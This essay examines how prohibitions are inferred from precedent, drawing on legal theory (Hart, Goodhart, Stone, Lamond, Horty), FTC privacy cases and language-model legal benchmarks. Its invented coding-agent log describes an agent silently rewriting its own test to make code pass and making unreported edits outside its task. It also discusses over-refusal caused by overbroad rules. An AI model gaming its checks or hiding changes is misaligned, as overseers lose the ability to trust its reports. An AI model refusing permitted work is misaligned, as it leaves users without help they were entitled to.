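# Inferring unstated prohibitions from precedent cases of wrongdoing

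## What a record of past wrongdoing contains and what can be inferred from it

Inferring an unstated prohibition from precedent means working out what an authority forbids by studying acts it has already judged. Common-law judges do this where no statute covers a dispute. Content moderators do it when a forum enforces more than its posted rules cover, and an AI system may have to do it if its developer supplies examples of bad conduct instead of a policy. The inference starts from a set of past acts, each with a verdict, and produces a verdict on one new act or, more ambitiously, a general prohibition covering acts that nobody has yet committed.

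We can write a past case as a pair (X, v), where X is the set of facts that held and v is either "violation" or "allowed". The record is a list of such pairs. Given a new act with facts Y, the decision-maker has to supply the missing v. She can use a rule of the form "any act with facts R is a violation" and check whether Y contains R, or she can compare Y with the recorded cases directly, without stating a rule. Legal philosophers disagree about what courts do with precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* sets out three rival accounts: that a precedent lays down a rule, that it applies an underlying principle, or that it records a decision on the balance of reasons.

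In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates the difficulty of inferring a rule from an example with two fathers on their way to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy must guess whether it matters which hand removes the hat or how slowly, whether the hat must go under the seat, and whether he may put it back on once he is inside. Hart says the child relies on common sense and on what he knows of the things adults think important, so most of the help comes from outside the example.

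A record of wrongdoing is harder to learn from than a father's example of right conduct. A boy who copies every detail of that example, even the needless ones, stays out of trouble. He can't use a violation this way, because each one has many features, and changing any of them might or might not have made the act acceptable.

Writing the rule down only partly solves this problem, for two reasons that Hart gives. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly excludes cars, but its drafter has probably not decided whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. An official who encounters the toy has to ask whether it is enough like a car in the respects that matter. Applying a precedent requires the same comparison. People therefore need this kind of reasoning in borderline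 cases even when they have a written rule, and from the start when they don't.

### What a case record holds

A precedent is a past case whose facts and outcome someone uses to decide a later one. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, uses an old dictionary definition that says a precedent may serve as "an example or rule" for later cases. The facts and the verdict supply the example, but a reader usually has to construct the rule. The case base is all the decided cases available to the decision-maker.

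In law a precedent also has binding force. A later court must follow it or show that the new facts differ, even if the judge thinks the earlier decision was a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this practical authority and contrasts it with theoretical authority, which a decision has when there is good reason to believe the court got it right. Anyone who gives a moderator or an AI system a log of past verdicts has to decide whether the verdicts are binding or only evidence of the reviewers' standards. A reader can discard a verdict that looks like a mistake if the verdicts are only evidence, but must follow it in similar cases if they are binding.

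A precedent binds only in cases that are "the same" as the old one, and no two cases are identical, since they differ at least in time or place. Lawyers therefore speak of sameness in all relevant respects, which leaves open what counts as relevant. A full judgment gives some guidance, and in the encyclopedia's breakdown it has five parts: the facts, the legal issue in dispute, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the issue, and the result, meaning which side won. From these a later court constructs the ratio decidendi, the rule or reason on which the outcome depends. Other remarks in the judgment, called obiter dicta, do not bind. Judges seldom state the ratio of their own decisions, and when they do, their wording does not bind later courts. *A Formal Model of Ratio Decidendi* notes that legal scholars dispute whether the ratio exists, although a working system of precedent has to assume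 some agreement about what in a case is authoritative.

Outside the courts, the record is usually thinner. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested moderation models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. In one condition, a model received no written policy, only past messages similar to the new one (normally the five nearest), each with the decision it had received. The model therefore had only two of the five parts of a judgment, the facts and the result. For one dataset, the researchers also ran a version with arbitrary identifiers in place of policy names, so that a model could not use the names as clues.

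Other designers add the reasons back. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes a guardrail (a component that blocks or steers an AI system's actions) that judges images using precedents with written rationales. Its worked examples include violating images that the model missed without precedents and acceptable images that it wrongly flagged. The examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they are evidence that a stated reason can correct both kinds of error, but not of how often it will.

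### The acts that were examined and allowed

Most records of wrongdoing leave out conduct that someone investigated and found acceptable. American privacy regulation is an example. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, count more than 170 privacy complaints by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Nearly all were settled or dropped, so there are few court decisions, and companies read the complaints and settlements instead. Chris Wolf, a privacy lawyer who reads every settlement order as it appears, told Solove and Hartzog that a company can expect an investigation if it engages in the same conduct as that described in an order, or similar conduct.

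The Federal Trade Commission generally keeps its investigations private until it files a complaint, so if its staff examine a company's practices and find nothing wrong, other companies will normally never hear of it. The published complaints also leave out close cases, which are the ones a careful company would most like to see. David Vladeck, a former director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said of data security that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" to the Commission.

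Critics such as the legal scholar Michael Scott say that the data security complaints and orders give companies limited guidance on what they should or should not do. Solove and Hartzog disagree. They find that the settlements have developed in a predictable pattern, much as common law does, and that some standards have become specific enough to resemble rules. These views conflict less than they appear to, because a long series of violations can describe bad practice in great detail and still give little idea of where the boundary with acceptable practice lies.

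In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.*, 799 F.3d 236 (2015), a US appeals court considered how much companies can learn from such a series. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times, and the FTC alleged that its security was unfair to consumers. Wyndham argued that earlier complaints against other firms listed faults which only "taken together" broke the law, without identifying the ones that mattered. The court held that even a complaint that leaves out the necessary and sufficient conditions of a violation can help companies with similar practices see that they might be liable. But it agreed with Wyndham that the settlement orders, in which a defendant admits nothing and promises future measures, were "of little use" for learning what the law specifically required.

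The court in *Wyndham* applied a low standard. A company need only be able to foresee that a court *could* find against it, and the complaints were backed by a statute with a general cost-benefit test. *Wyndham* thus supports inferring a warning from past violations, which is much weaker than inferring a rule with a boundary. A business can often heed a warning by avoiding anything similar. Someone who must judge the next case needs more than that, and so does an AI system with work to finish. If the system avoids everything that resembles a past violation, it will also refuse or abandon tasks that were safe and authorised, a fault known as over-refusal.

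Some records also include compliant cases. One of the datasets that Mazzoni and Failla used pairs each comment that broke a Reddit community's rule with a comment from the same discussion that counts as compliant. Another, built around Facebook's hate-speech policy, consists mostly of violations. A model that flagged nearly everything could score fairly well on such a dataset, so the researchers report several measures to detect indiscriminate flagging.

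### A coding agent and its log

An invented record, small enough to work through by hand, brings these points together. A software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that edits programs on a user's instructions and runs tests to check its own work. When something about a job looks odd, a human reviewer examines it and enters a verdict in a log. The log describes each act by its factors. A factor is a kind of fact that counts for one outcome and against the other. Three factors count toward a violation:

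- W1: the agent changed the test that checks its own work.
- W2: it did not report the change.
- W3: it touched files outside the task.

Two count toward allowing the act:

- P1: the user had authorised the change.
- P2: the change was easily undone.

The log holds three decided cases, and three new ones are waiting. A dash means that the factor was absent.

| Case | W1 | W2 | W3 | P1 | P2 | Verdict |
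|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | – | – | yes | violation |
| B | yes | – | – | yes | – | allowed |
| C | – | yes | yes | yes | – | violation |
| D | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | ? |
| E | yes | – | – | – | yes | ? |
| F | yes | yes | – | yes | – | ? |

In Case A, the agent could not get its code to pass a test, so it rewrote the test and did not mention it, though one command would have restored the original. In Case B, the user had said that a test was out of date and could be removed. The agent replaced it and said so in its summary, and the reviewer did not object, even though the old version was hard to recover. In Case C, the agent had the user's permission to change a shared settings file unrelated to its task. It did not mention the change, and the reviewer recorded a violation.

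In the first new case, D, the agent does what it did in Case A and also edits an unrelated file. Is that acceptable on any reading of the log? In E, it rewrites the test without permission but reports this at once, and the change is easy to reverse. Whether E is a violation seems to depend on whether the rewriting or the silence was wrong in Case A. In F, the user has authorised a new test, and the agent writes it but doesn't mention it. Does the permission in Case B cover that, or does Case C suggest that the agent must report even permitted changes? Most readers will have an opinion on all three cases, but will probably be more confident about some than others.

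The log alone leaves most combinations of factors undecided. Five factors can combine in 32 ways, and only three of those combinations have verdicts. The other 29 could each go either way, so 2²⁹ complete sets of verdicts, about 537 million, are consistent with the log. If the reviewer assumes that adding a W factor never turns a violation into an allowed act, and that adding a P factor never turns an allowed act into a violation, fewer than 7,581 sets remain. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumption rather than the three cases.

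The table also has no column for the programming language, the hour of the day or the length of the test. Whoever drew it up had decided that these things do not matter, and so had answered some of the hat questions before anyone compared two cases. The table does not record reasons either. If the reviewer had written "because the agent hid the change" beside Case A, E would look rather different.

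### Four ways the inference can fail

A rule drawn from the log may be too narrow. Someone could infer from Case A the rule "do not silently change your own test when the change is easy to undo". This rule fits the case but doesn't prohibit silent changes that are hard to undo, which are surely worse. The error is to treat a mitigating fact, that the change was easy to undo, as part of the definition of the offence.

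The opposite error is an overbroad rule, which fits the past violations but also forbids acts that should be allowed. "Never change the test" accounts for Case A and is consistent with Case C, and only Case B contradicts it. If the company had logged only violations, Case B would be missing, and an agent that had learned this rule would refuse a user's plain request to replace an obsolete test.

People misjudge differences between cases even when they have sensible rules. F differs from Case B only in the agent's silence. A reviewer treats that silence as trivial if she clears F because a colleague cleared Case B, and as decisive if she condemns F because of it. Either judgment could be wrong, and looking at Case B again will not show which one is.

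Finally, past cases can conflict, and the decision-maker may settle the conflict without grounds. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a small legal example in which one precedent requires a new case to be decided for the plaintiff and another requires it to be decided for the defendant. A similar problem arises when several rules fit the precedents equally well. Judges then choose by considerations such as justice or policy, as Caputo describes, and give reasons that later decision-makers can use. Choosing is not improper, but the decision-maker fails by following whichever case came to mind first and then presenting the result as what precedent required. A user whose job is blocked in that way will find it hard to object, because the log does not include the actual basis of the decision.

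## Extracting a rule from a single decided case

Lawyers have two classic methods for finding the ratio decidendi of a case. Eugene Wambaugh's inversion test checks whether the decision depended on a proposed rule. Arthur Goodhart's method builds a rule from the facts. Both men had in mind judgments with pages of reasoning, so their methods are harder to use on a log that records only facts and verdicts.

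### Reversing a proposition

Wambaugh, who taught law at Harvard, set out his test in *The Study of Cases*, a handbook from the 1890s. The reader writes down the supposed proposition of law, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had accepted the reversed version. If it couldn't, the case is a precedent for the original proposition, and perhaps for others too. Otherwise the case is not a precedent for that proposition, however sensible it may be.

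Wambaugh's test is good at separating the ratio from obiter dicta. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's careless credit reference. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that someone who gives careless advice can be liable to those who rely on it. But the bank had disclaimed responsibility, so it won. It would also have won if careless advisers were never liable, which makes the statement about liability obiter. Later courts still built a branch of negligence law on that statement, so the test can show that a remark doesn't bind, but not how much influence it will have.

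Case A, in which the coding agent silently rewrote its own test but the change was easy to undo, is harder because the log contains no reasons. Suppose we propose that rewriting your own test is enough for a violation. If we reverse this and assume that rewriting it is *not* enough, the reviewer could still have condemned the agent for rewriting the test and then keeping quiet, so Case A is not a precedent for the proposition. The proposition that silence about a change is enough fails for the same reason. The proposition that rewriting the test and keeping quiet are enough together passes, because if they were not, nothing else in the record could support the verdict. But a longer version, that silently rewriting your own test is a violation when the change is easy to undo, also passes, and Wambaugh's test gives no reason to prefer the shorter one.

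Reversing a proposition to see whether the verdict changes can also lead us to reject the true ground of a decision. If the reviewer thought that rewriting the test and staying silent were each enough to justify the verdict, reversing either proposition leaves the other to support it, so the method rejects both. The same problem arises whenever a court gives two sufficient grounds for one result.

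### Building a rule from the material facts

*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* gives four reasons against adopting whatever rule the judge announced. The opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide or too narrow, and several judges in an appeal court may announce unrelated rules.

Goodhart, an Oxford jurist, proposed in 1930 to look instead at which facts the judge treated as material and what the judge decided based on them. The facts a judge sets aside can matter as much as the ones she relies on, as in his best-known illustration, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, the contractors were negligent, and water escaped into a neighbour's mine. The judges held the mill owner liable and treated the contractors' negligence as immaterial. Leaving that fact out turns an ordinary case about carelessness into a rule of strict liability, under which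 a person who brings something dangerous onto his land is liable for the damage if it escapes, even if he was careful.

Goodhart also held that when a decision has no opinion, the reader should treat every fact in the record as material unless it is plainly irrelevant, as the time, the place and the names of the parties usually are. Applied to Case A, this method produces a single rule: an agent commits a violation if it rewrites its own test in a way that is easy to undo and does not report the change.

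Wambaugh's test therefore allows a rule that omits reversibility, while Goodhart's method requires the rule to include it. In the pending Case F, the agent silently wrote a new test with the user's permission, and the change was not easy to undo. The shorter rule prohibits this, but Goodhart's rule does not cover it. Under Goodhart's method, Case A would also not be direct authority for F if the user's permission is a new material fact, although it may still be useful as an analogy.

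Goodhart's rule for Case A has already proved too narrow, because it does not prohibit silent changes that are hard to undo. His method goes wrong here because he considers only whether a fact mattered, not which side it helped. One sentence of reasoning from the reviewer, such as "it makes no difference that the old test can be restored", would have helped more than several extra columns of facts, because Goodhart would then have dropped reversibility from the rule, as he dropped the contractors' negligence in *Rylands*.

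### Stone's objection

The legal philosopher Julius Stone argued in 1959 that even a complete list of a case's material facts does not determine a single rule, because we can describe each fact at several levels of generality. His example was *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a famous British negligence case.

In 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue ginger beer in an opaque bottle at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She alleged that she had drunk some before the remains of a snail came out of the bottle, and that she fell ill. She had no contract with the manufacturer, David Stevenson, but sued him for negligence. In 1932 the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that he owed her a duty of care if her allegations were true.

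Suppose we agree that four facts were material: the snail, the bottle, the manufacturer and the illness. Each has wider descriptions that are equally true.

| Fact | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | a snail | any noxious foreign body | any defect |
| What carried it | a bottle of ginger beer | any container of food or drink | any product |
| Who was careless | a maker of soft drinks | any manufacturer | anyone who works on goods |
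| The harm | stomach illness | any physical harm | any loss |

Choosing one description from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules, all of which make Stevenson liable. The narrowest would hardly ever apply again. The widest would make a careless mechanic liable for the profits a stranger lost when a van broke down. If we may also drop a fact as immaterial, each row has four options and there are 256 combinations, including the absurd one that drops every fact. Stone's own list had more facts and more levels.

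Stone concluded that people use the word "ratio" for two things. The *descriptive* ratio is the reasoning that led the court to its decision, and a careful reader can often recover it from the judgment. The *prescriptive* ratio is the rule that binds later courts. Stone thought that the later court states this rule by choosing a level of generality for each fact.

Lücke, who considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio yet proposed, defends it by clarifying its terms. "Facts" should mean the actual facts of the precedent, which later judges compare with new facts by analogy, rather than classes of facts from which they deduce an answer. "Material" should mean important for justifying the decision. On this reading, nobody has to choose among the 81 rules when the court decides the case. But the choice comes back later, because a judge deciding whether harmful underwear is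 relevantly like a bottle of contaminated ginger beer needs some view about which description matters, even if she never writes it down as a rule.

Case A has the same problem. The agent altered what is listed in the log as "the test that checks its own work", but "any check on its work" or "anything that lets the user see what it did" would fit equally well. Only these wider descriptions cover an agent switching off a tool that records its errors.

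### What narrows the choice

Stated reasons rule out some levels of generality. In *Donoghue*, Lord Atkin, the leading judge, said that manufacturers of "products" owe a duty to consumers when there is no reasonable chance of an intermediate inspection, so the decision was plainly not about ginger beer alone. In the same speech, he stated a far wider principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone they ought to foresee their acts will closely and directly affect. Later courts have argued ever since about the gap between these two levels.

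The meaning of a stated rule also depends on the facts behind it. Caputo's example is the American rule that the government may restrict speech which poses a "clear and present danger". The phrase means little without the facts of *Schenck v United States*, where the rule began, and of later cases that courts analysed in the same way. Similarly, a reviewer who writes "the agent hid the change" leaves open whether a mention on page forty of a summary counts as hiding.

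Later decisions rule out all but one of the 81 rules in the table. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), a man developed a severe skin disease from woollen underwear in which the manufacturer had left a chemical. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, found the manufacturer liable. For one rule to explain both cases, the source of the harm must be "any defect" and the thing that carried it "any product", while the defendant can't be "a maker of soft drinks" nor the harm "stomach illness". That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 rules. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), the Court of Appeal held engineers liable to a visitor injured in a lift that they had repaired badly, which removes "any manufacturer" and leaves two. In *Muirhead v Industrial Tank Specialities* (1985), a fish merchant's lobsters died when the motors of his pumps failed. He could recover from the motors' manufacturer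 for the dead lobsters and the financial loss that followed from their deaths, but not for his other lost profits. This removes "any loss" and leaves one rule.

Extending *Donoghue* to underwear in *Grant* was harder than the arithmetic makes it look. A court that disliked the expansion could have limited *Donoghue* to food and drink and treated *Grant* as the start of a separate rule. A decision like *Grant* narrows that choice for later courts, but the judges who make it have to choose without its guidance.

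The first person to apply a precedent can look to the purpose of the rule. The bottle's opacity mattered because neither the café owner nor the customer could have found the snail, so only the manufacturer could have prevented the harm. Nothing similar makes the ginger relevant. If tests exist so that users can tell whether the code works, a coding agent that switches off an error log does the same kind of harm as the agent in Case A, but one that renames a test file does not. A purpose can be wide or narrow, however. "Users should know whether the code works" and "users should know everything the agent did" both explain Case A, but only the second would prohibit an unreported change to a colour scheme.

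### Rule, result or reason

Even when people agree on the best wording of a rule, they can disagree about what effect it has on later decision-makers. The most familiar view is that a precedent creates a binding rule, much as a statute does. The best argument for this view is that people can plan around rules. An agent told "never change your own test silently" does not have to weigh anything, and a reviewer who finds the result harsh cannot avoid it by weighing the facts again.

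The main difficulty is that judges do not treat precedents this way. Even a lower court may decline to apply an earlier rule because the new case has an additional feature, but no court may add exceptions to a statute so freely. If judges can modify a rule whenever they see good reason, it is hard to say how the rule constrains them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replies that judges may only narrow the rule, and that the narrower rule must still support the outcome of the earlier case.

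Others hold that only the result binds. A later decision-maker must repeat the old outcome if the new case is at least as strong for it, and is otherwise free. This view needs no canonical wording, so it suits records without reasons. It also avoids attributing to a reviewer a general policy she may never have had. But it settles very little. Case A would settle Case D, where the agent did the same things and also edited an unrelated file, but would leave both E and F open. Someone must also have already decided which facts make a case stronger, which the result alone does not show.

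Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher at Oxford, defends a third view in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005). He argues that a precedent records a judgment that certain reasons were sufficient for the outcome in the context of that case, including any reasons against that outcome. A later court must treat the earlier decision as correct, so it must reach the same result when those reasons are present again, unless the new case differs in a relevant way that the earlier court did not have to consider.

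This handles the problem of reversibility well. On the most natural reading of Case A, silently rewriting a test was enough for a violation even though the change was easy to undo, so reversibility counted against a violation but was outweighed. If the change in a later case is hard to undo, the argument for a violation is stronger, whereas Goodhart's method would make the precedent inapplicable. Case F stays open because the reviewer of Case A never had to weigh a user's permission against the agent's silence.

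The best argument for Lamond's account is that it makes sense of what judges do when they distinguish a precedent. They are pointing out that the earlier court never faced this combination of facts, not rewriting that court's rule. The drawback is weaker guidance. A determined judge can nearly always find a new fact and call it relevant, so people who want to know in advance what is forbidden must predict which differences she will accept. The account also fits poorly with precedents that settle the meaning of a statutory term, which later courts often apply just as they would a rule.

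For a reviewer working from a log, Lamond's account still seems the most useful of the three, because it draws more from each case than the bare result without assuming that the reviewer who decided the case settled questions she never considered. But this requires someone to record which facts she relied on. Formal models provide exact tests of both views, the result model for bare outcomes and the reason model for something close to Lamond's account.

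### How well language models find a ratio

Few researchers have directly tested whether a language model can read a full judgment and state its ratio. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list separating ratio from obiter among the main obstacles to using AI in judging, but their study is conceptual and includes no experiment. Most existing tests cover a related task.

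Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) come closest in *LP-Eval*, which they describe as the first systematic study of how models write and evaluate legal propositions. They took 50 paragraphs from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union and had two open models, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3, each write a general statement of law from every paragraph, with the surrounding citations as context. Two annotators with legal training judged 95 of the 100 propositions valid. The other five did not properly state what the law requires or permits. On a scale from 1 to 3, the propositions averaged 2.96 for independence from the facts of the case, 2.95 for fidelity to the source, 2.65 for generality and 2.50 overall.

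These are good scores for models well short of the best available. But the researchers gave the models a short paragraph in which the court was already stating law, so the models did not have to find the ratio in pages of other material or decide how general a rule to draw from the facts. Propositions from famous cases also scored higher overall than those from recent ones, 2.66 against 2.35. That could reflect what the models remembered from training, although the researchers suggest that the two groups of judgments differ in structure. When GPT-OSS itself graded the propositions, the groups' scores did not differ significantly.

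Other researchers give models more of the judgment. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses a prompt for Italian tax decisions that closely resembles Goodhart's method. The model must list the facts relevant to an issue precisely enough for another judge to decide a similar issue consistently. *SG-LegalCite* (2026) extracts legal principles from Singapore judgments, and experts check a sample. It uses a language model rather than pattern-matching because courts usually embed principles among case comparisons, factual distinctions and discussions of policy.

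In *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits*, Molinari, Amantea and colleagues (2025) tested the public version of ChatGPT from September 2024 on 60 Italian judgments in which experts had marked 682 principles of law, about 11 per judgment. ChatGPT typically found three to five, however many a judgment contained. But 595 of the 682 principles were quotations or paraphrases of earlier rulings, and the researchers prompted the model to copy out passages with certain verbal signals, so the experiment measured thoroughness in finding citations far more than legal understanding.

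Newer models also have trouble with missing material. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) asked 13 models whether prepared statements about Korean court materials were true or false. It scored them using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model's answers of a given kind are right with how many of the items of that kind it finds. Across four judicial tasks, the models averaged only 0.450 on items where the false statement left out something legally essential, roughly what coin-flipping would achieve on a balanced set. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.533. In one example, a smaller model accepted a summary that correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to decide. The summary omitted the evidence for that finding and the court's answer to the lower court, so a reader would learn the result but little about the material facts.

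In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models sets of five to ten similar Chinese cases with the statutory citations removed and asked for the rules behind them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model with a direct prompt, had an F1 score of about 67%. It found 75% of the rules that came from statutes but only 43% of the implicit ones, and no model with a direct prompt found more than 48% of the implicit rules. Repeated rounds of proposing and checking rules raised that best figure to 65%, but also produced more wrong rules. Fan and colleagues report that models tended to over-generalise, as a reader would by always choosing the right-hand column of the *Donoghue* table.

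Newer models would probably do better, but they won't remove a flaw in the task itself. Fan and colleagues count any extra-legal pattern that shapes outcomes as an implicit rule. Their example is that male defendants often receive harsher sentences than women for comparable offences. This is a regularity in what courts do, but no court gave it as a reason, and it has no authority over the next case on any of the three views above. A model that learns prohibitions from a moderation log could pick up the reviewers' biases in the same way.

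The largest body of evidence concerns whether models can recognise a case's holding. In CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions, a model reads a passage from an American judgment that cites an earlier case and picks which of five holdings the passage attributes to that case. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) reports a macro F1 (the average of the scores for the five answer positions) of 0.744 for GPT-4o. Replacing the case names and citations with invented ones lowered the score only to 0.728, so the model was probably not just reciting memorised cases. By October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 88.2% of the same questions correctly, the best result among the generative models tested in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026).

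Recognising a holding is much easier than extracting one, because another court has already put it into words at a suitable level of generality. Demir also made the task harder by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and by adding the option "none of these" to every question. When no holding was correct, the generative models still picked one between 38% and 86% of the time. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, did so in 30% of these questions, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was present. A company that asks a model which past violation covers a new act should therefore expect it to name one fairly often when none does.

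## How a set of past cases binds the next decision

A reviewer with several decided cases needs to know which verdicts they allow her to reach on a new act. In *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), the philosopher John Horty gives a precise answer, which he first published in 2011. It builds on Lamond's view that a precedent records which reasons were sufficient in their context. Horty turns that judgment into a ranking, in which the reasons the decision rested on outweigh the reasons against it. His paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) describes courts as generating "a social priority ordering on reasons" rather than creating and modifying rules. Later decision-makers may add to the ranking but may not contradict it.

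### From a verdict to a ranking

Earlier we wrote a past case as a pair (X, v), where X is the set of facts and v is the verdict. Horty adds a reason R, so a case becomes (X, R, v). The facts in X are now factors, and R contains some or all of the factors that favour v. In Case A, X is {W1, W2, P2} and v is "violation", so R could be {W1, W2}, {W1} or {W2}. R could not include P2, the ease of undoing the change, because it counted in the agent's favour.

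Let X⁺ be the factors in X that favour the verdict and X⁻ the factors that oppose it. Take any set S of factors for the winning side and any set T of factors for the losing side. The case ranks S above T whenever

R ⊆ S and T ⊆ X⁻,

that is, whenever S includes the whole reason and T includes nothing that the reason did not already defeat. If the reason in Case A was {W1}, the case ranks {W1} above {P2}. It also ranks {W1, W3} above {P2}, because a further reason for a violation cannot weaken the argument for one. It does not rank {W1} above {P1}, because the agent in Case A had no permission for the reviewer to weigh.

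The record contains the rankings from all its cases. It is inconsistent if it ranks some S above some T and also ranks T above S. A reviewer may give a new act a verdict and a reason only if the record stays consistent after she adds them. If one verdict would cause a contradiction whatever reason she gave, she must choose the other. If neither would, she may choose either. These rules assume that the record was consistent to begin with. Canavotto extends the model to inconsistent records in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*.

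In practice, the reviewer can check the precedents one at a time. A new act with factors Y must receive verdict v if some past case with that verdict meets both of these conditions:

- Y contains every factor in R.
- Every factor in Y that opposes v was already in X⁻.

This is the reason model. The result model has the same condition on opposing factors but replaces R with X⁺, so the new act must have every factor that favoured the old verdict. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the reason always includes every favourable factor. Horty's book calls the result model the a fortiori model, because it requires a verdict only when the new case is at least as strong as the old one in every respect.

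Liu and colleagues illustrate the reason model with imaginary disputes about trade secrets. A company sues a competitor that obtained its secret by deception. The company had taken security measures, but it had also told outsiders about the secret, and the information was available elsewhere. The court finds for the company because of the deception. Suppose that a second competitor also deceives a company that had taken security measures, and its only defence is that the information was available elsewhere. The court must find for the company again, since this competitor has one argument fewer than the first. But if a competitor bribes an employee for a secret that it could have worked out by taking the product apart, the court may decide either way, because it has not weighed those two facts against each other in any past case.

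### The three pending cases

Case D has the factors {W1, W2, W3, P2}. As in Case A, the agent rewrote its own test and did not say so. The only factor in its favour is that the change was easy to undo, but this was also true in Case A, which was still a violation. The edit to an unrelated file is a further factor against the agent. D must therefore be a violation, even under the result model.

E has the factors {W1, P2}. The result model does not decide E, because the agent reported the change and so the silence that supported the verdict in Case A is missing. Under the reason model, the decision in E depends on why the reviewer condemned Case A. If she relied on the rewriting and the silence together, she is free to allow E. If she relied on the rewriting alone, Case A ranks {W1} above {P2}, and those are the only factors in E. She must then record a violation, because allowing E would require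 the opposite ranking.

F has the factors {W1, W2, P1} because the agent rewrote the test silently, with the user's permission. Case A cannot settle F, however short its reason, because the agent in Case A had no permission. Case C can, because the agent there had permission too. If the reviewer condemned Case C for the silence and the out-of-scope edit together, Case C leaves F undecided, because the agent in F kept to its task. If silence alone was enough, {W2} outranks {P1}, and F must be a violation. Case B does not change that result, because it ranks permission above rewriting the test, but not above rewriting it silently.

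| Reason in Case A | Reason in Case C | D | E | F | Combinations settled, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | W2 and W3 | violation | open | open | 11 |
| W1 and W2 | W2 | violation | open | violation | 14 |
| W1 | W2 and W3 | violation | violation | open | 15 |
| W1 | W2 | violation | violation | violation | 18 |

Every row has the same facts and verdicts but different recorded reasons. A shorter reason forbids more because fewer facts have to recur for it to apply. In the top row, the reasons include every factor that favoured a violation, so the reason model gives the same answers as the result model. The cautious way to read a log without reasons is to assume that they included all of those factors.

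The effect of a short reason is easier to see in Liu and colleagues' translation of the reason model into logic, which treats each precedent as a verdict on a smaller case containing only the reason and the factors on the losing side. With {W1} as its reason, Case A becomes a verdict on {W1, P2}, which is Case E. A reviewer who writes "because the agent rewrote its own test" beside Case A has therefore also condemned an agent that rewrites a test and openly says so, perhaps without having considered that case.

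Even so, a reason of {W1} is weaker than a rule against rewriting tests. Case B contradicts the rule but not the reason, because {P1} can outrank {W1} while {W1} outranks {P2}. A short reason binds the decision on a new act only if that act's excuses already failed in the old case.

The record also limits the reasons a reviewer may give for a verdict that is open to her. Suppose an agent repeats what happened in Case C, silently editing an unrelated file with permission, but this time the edit is easy to undo. No row of the table requires her to find a violation. But if she allows the act because of the permission alone, she contradicts Case C, where the same two W factors outweighed permission. Her reason for allowing it must include the fact that the edit is easy to undo.

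Some decisions have more than one reason. In *Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) discuss a dispute involving the Newport Yacht Basin Association, in which the judge awarded legal fees on three grounds, each sufficient on its own: a clause in a sale agreement, a separate indemnity clause and general principles of fairness. Their solution is to store a separate reason for each ground. The log could likewise record both {W1} and {W2} for Case A, which avoids the problem that made Wambaugh's test fail.

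A remaining limitation is that one precedent must settle the new case by itself. Suppose the reason was {W1} in Case A and {W2} in Case C. Silence then outranks permission, permission outranks rewriting a test (from Case B), and rewriting a test outranks ease of reversal. The reason model does not let us combine these rankings to conclude that silence outranks ease of reversal, because no single case compared those two factors. It therefore does not require us to treat an unreported but easily reversed change as a violation if the change involves no test and no unrelated file. This restriction makes sense if a factor can matter more in some settings than in others, but it means that adding precedents helps less than one might expect.

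### Why most new cases escape

Five factors give only 32 combinations. The standard list for American trade-secret law, from an AI system called CATO, has 13 factors for each side. Each of the 26 may be present or absent, so there are 2²⁶ (67,108,864) possible combinations. Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider it unrealistic to expect enough precedents for the result model to give much guidance across so many.

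*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, shows how little one precedent covers. Bench-Capon and Atkinson list three factors for Mason, who won, and two for the distillery. Under the result model, a later case must have all three of Mason's factors and may have any of the other ten on his side, but can have no opposing factors beyond those two. That gives 2¹⁰ × 2² = 4,096 descriptions, or one in 16,384 of the 67 million possible. If a single factor was the reason for the decision, the case covers 2¹² × 2² = 16,384 descriptions, or one in 4,096. Most of the possible descriptions will never occur, because real cases usually involve a handful of factors and some combinations are much more common than others. The fractions therefore don't measure the chance that *Mason* will settle the next dispute.

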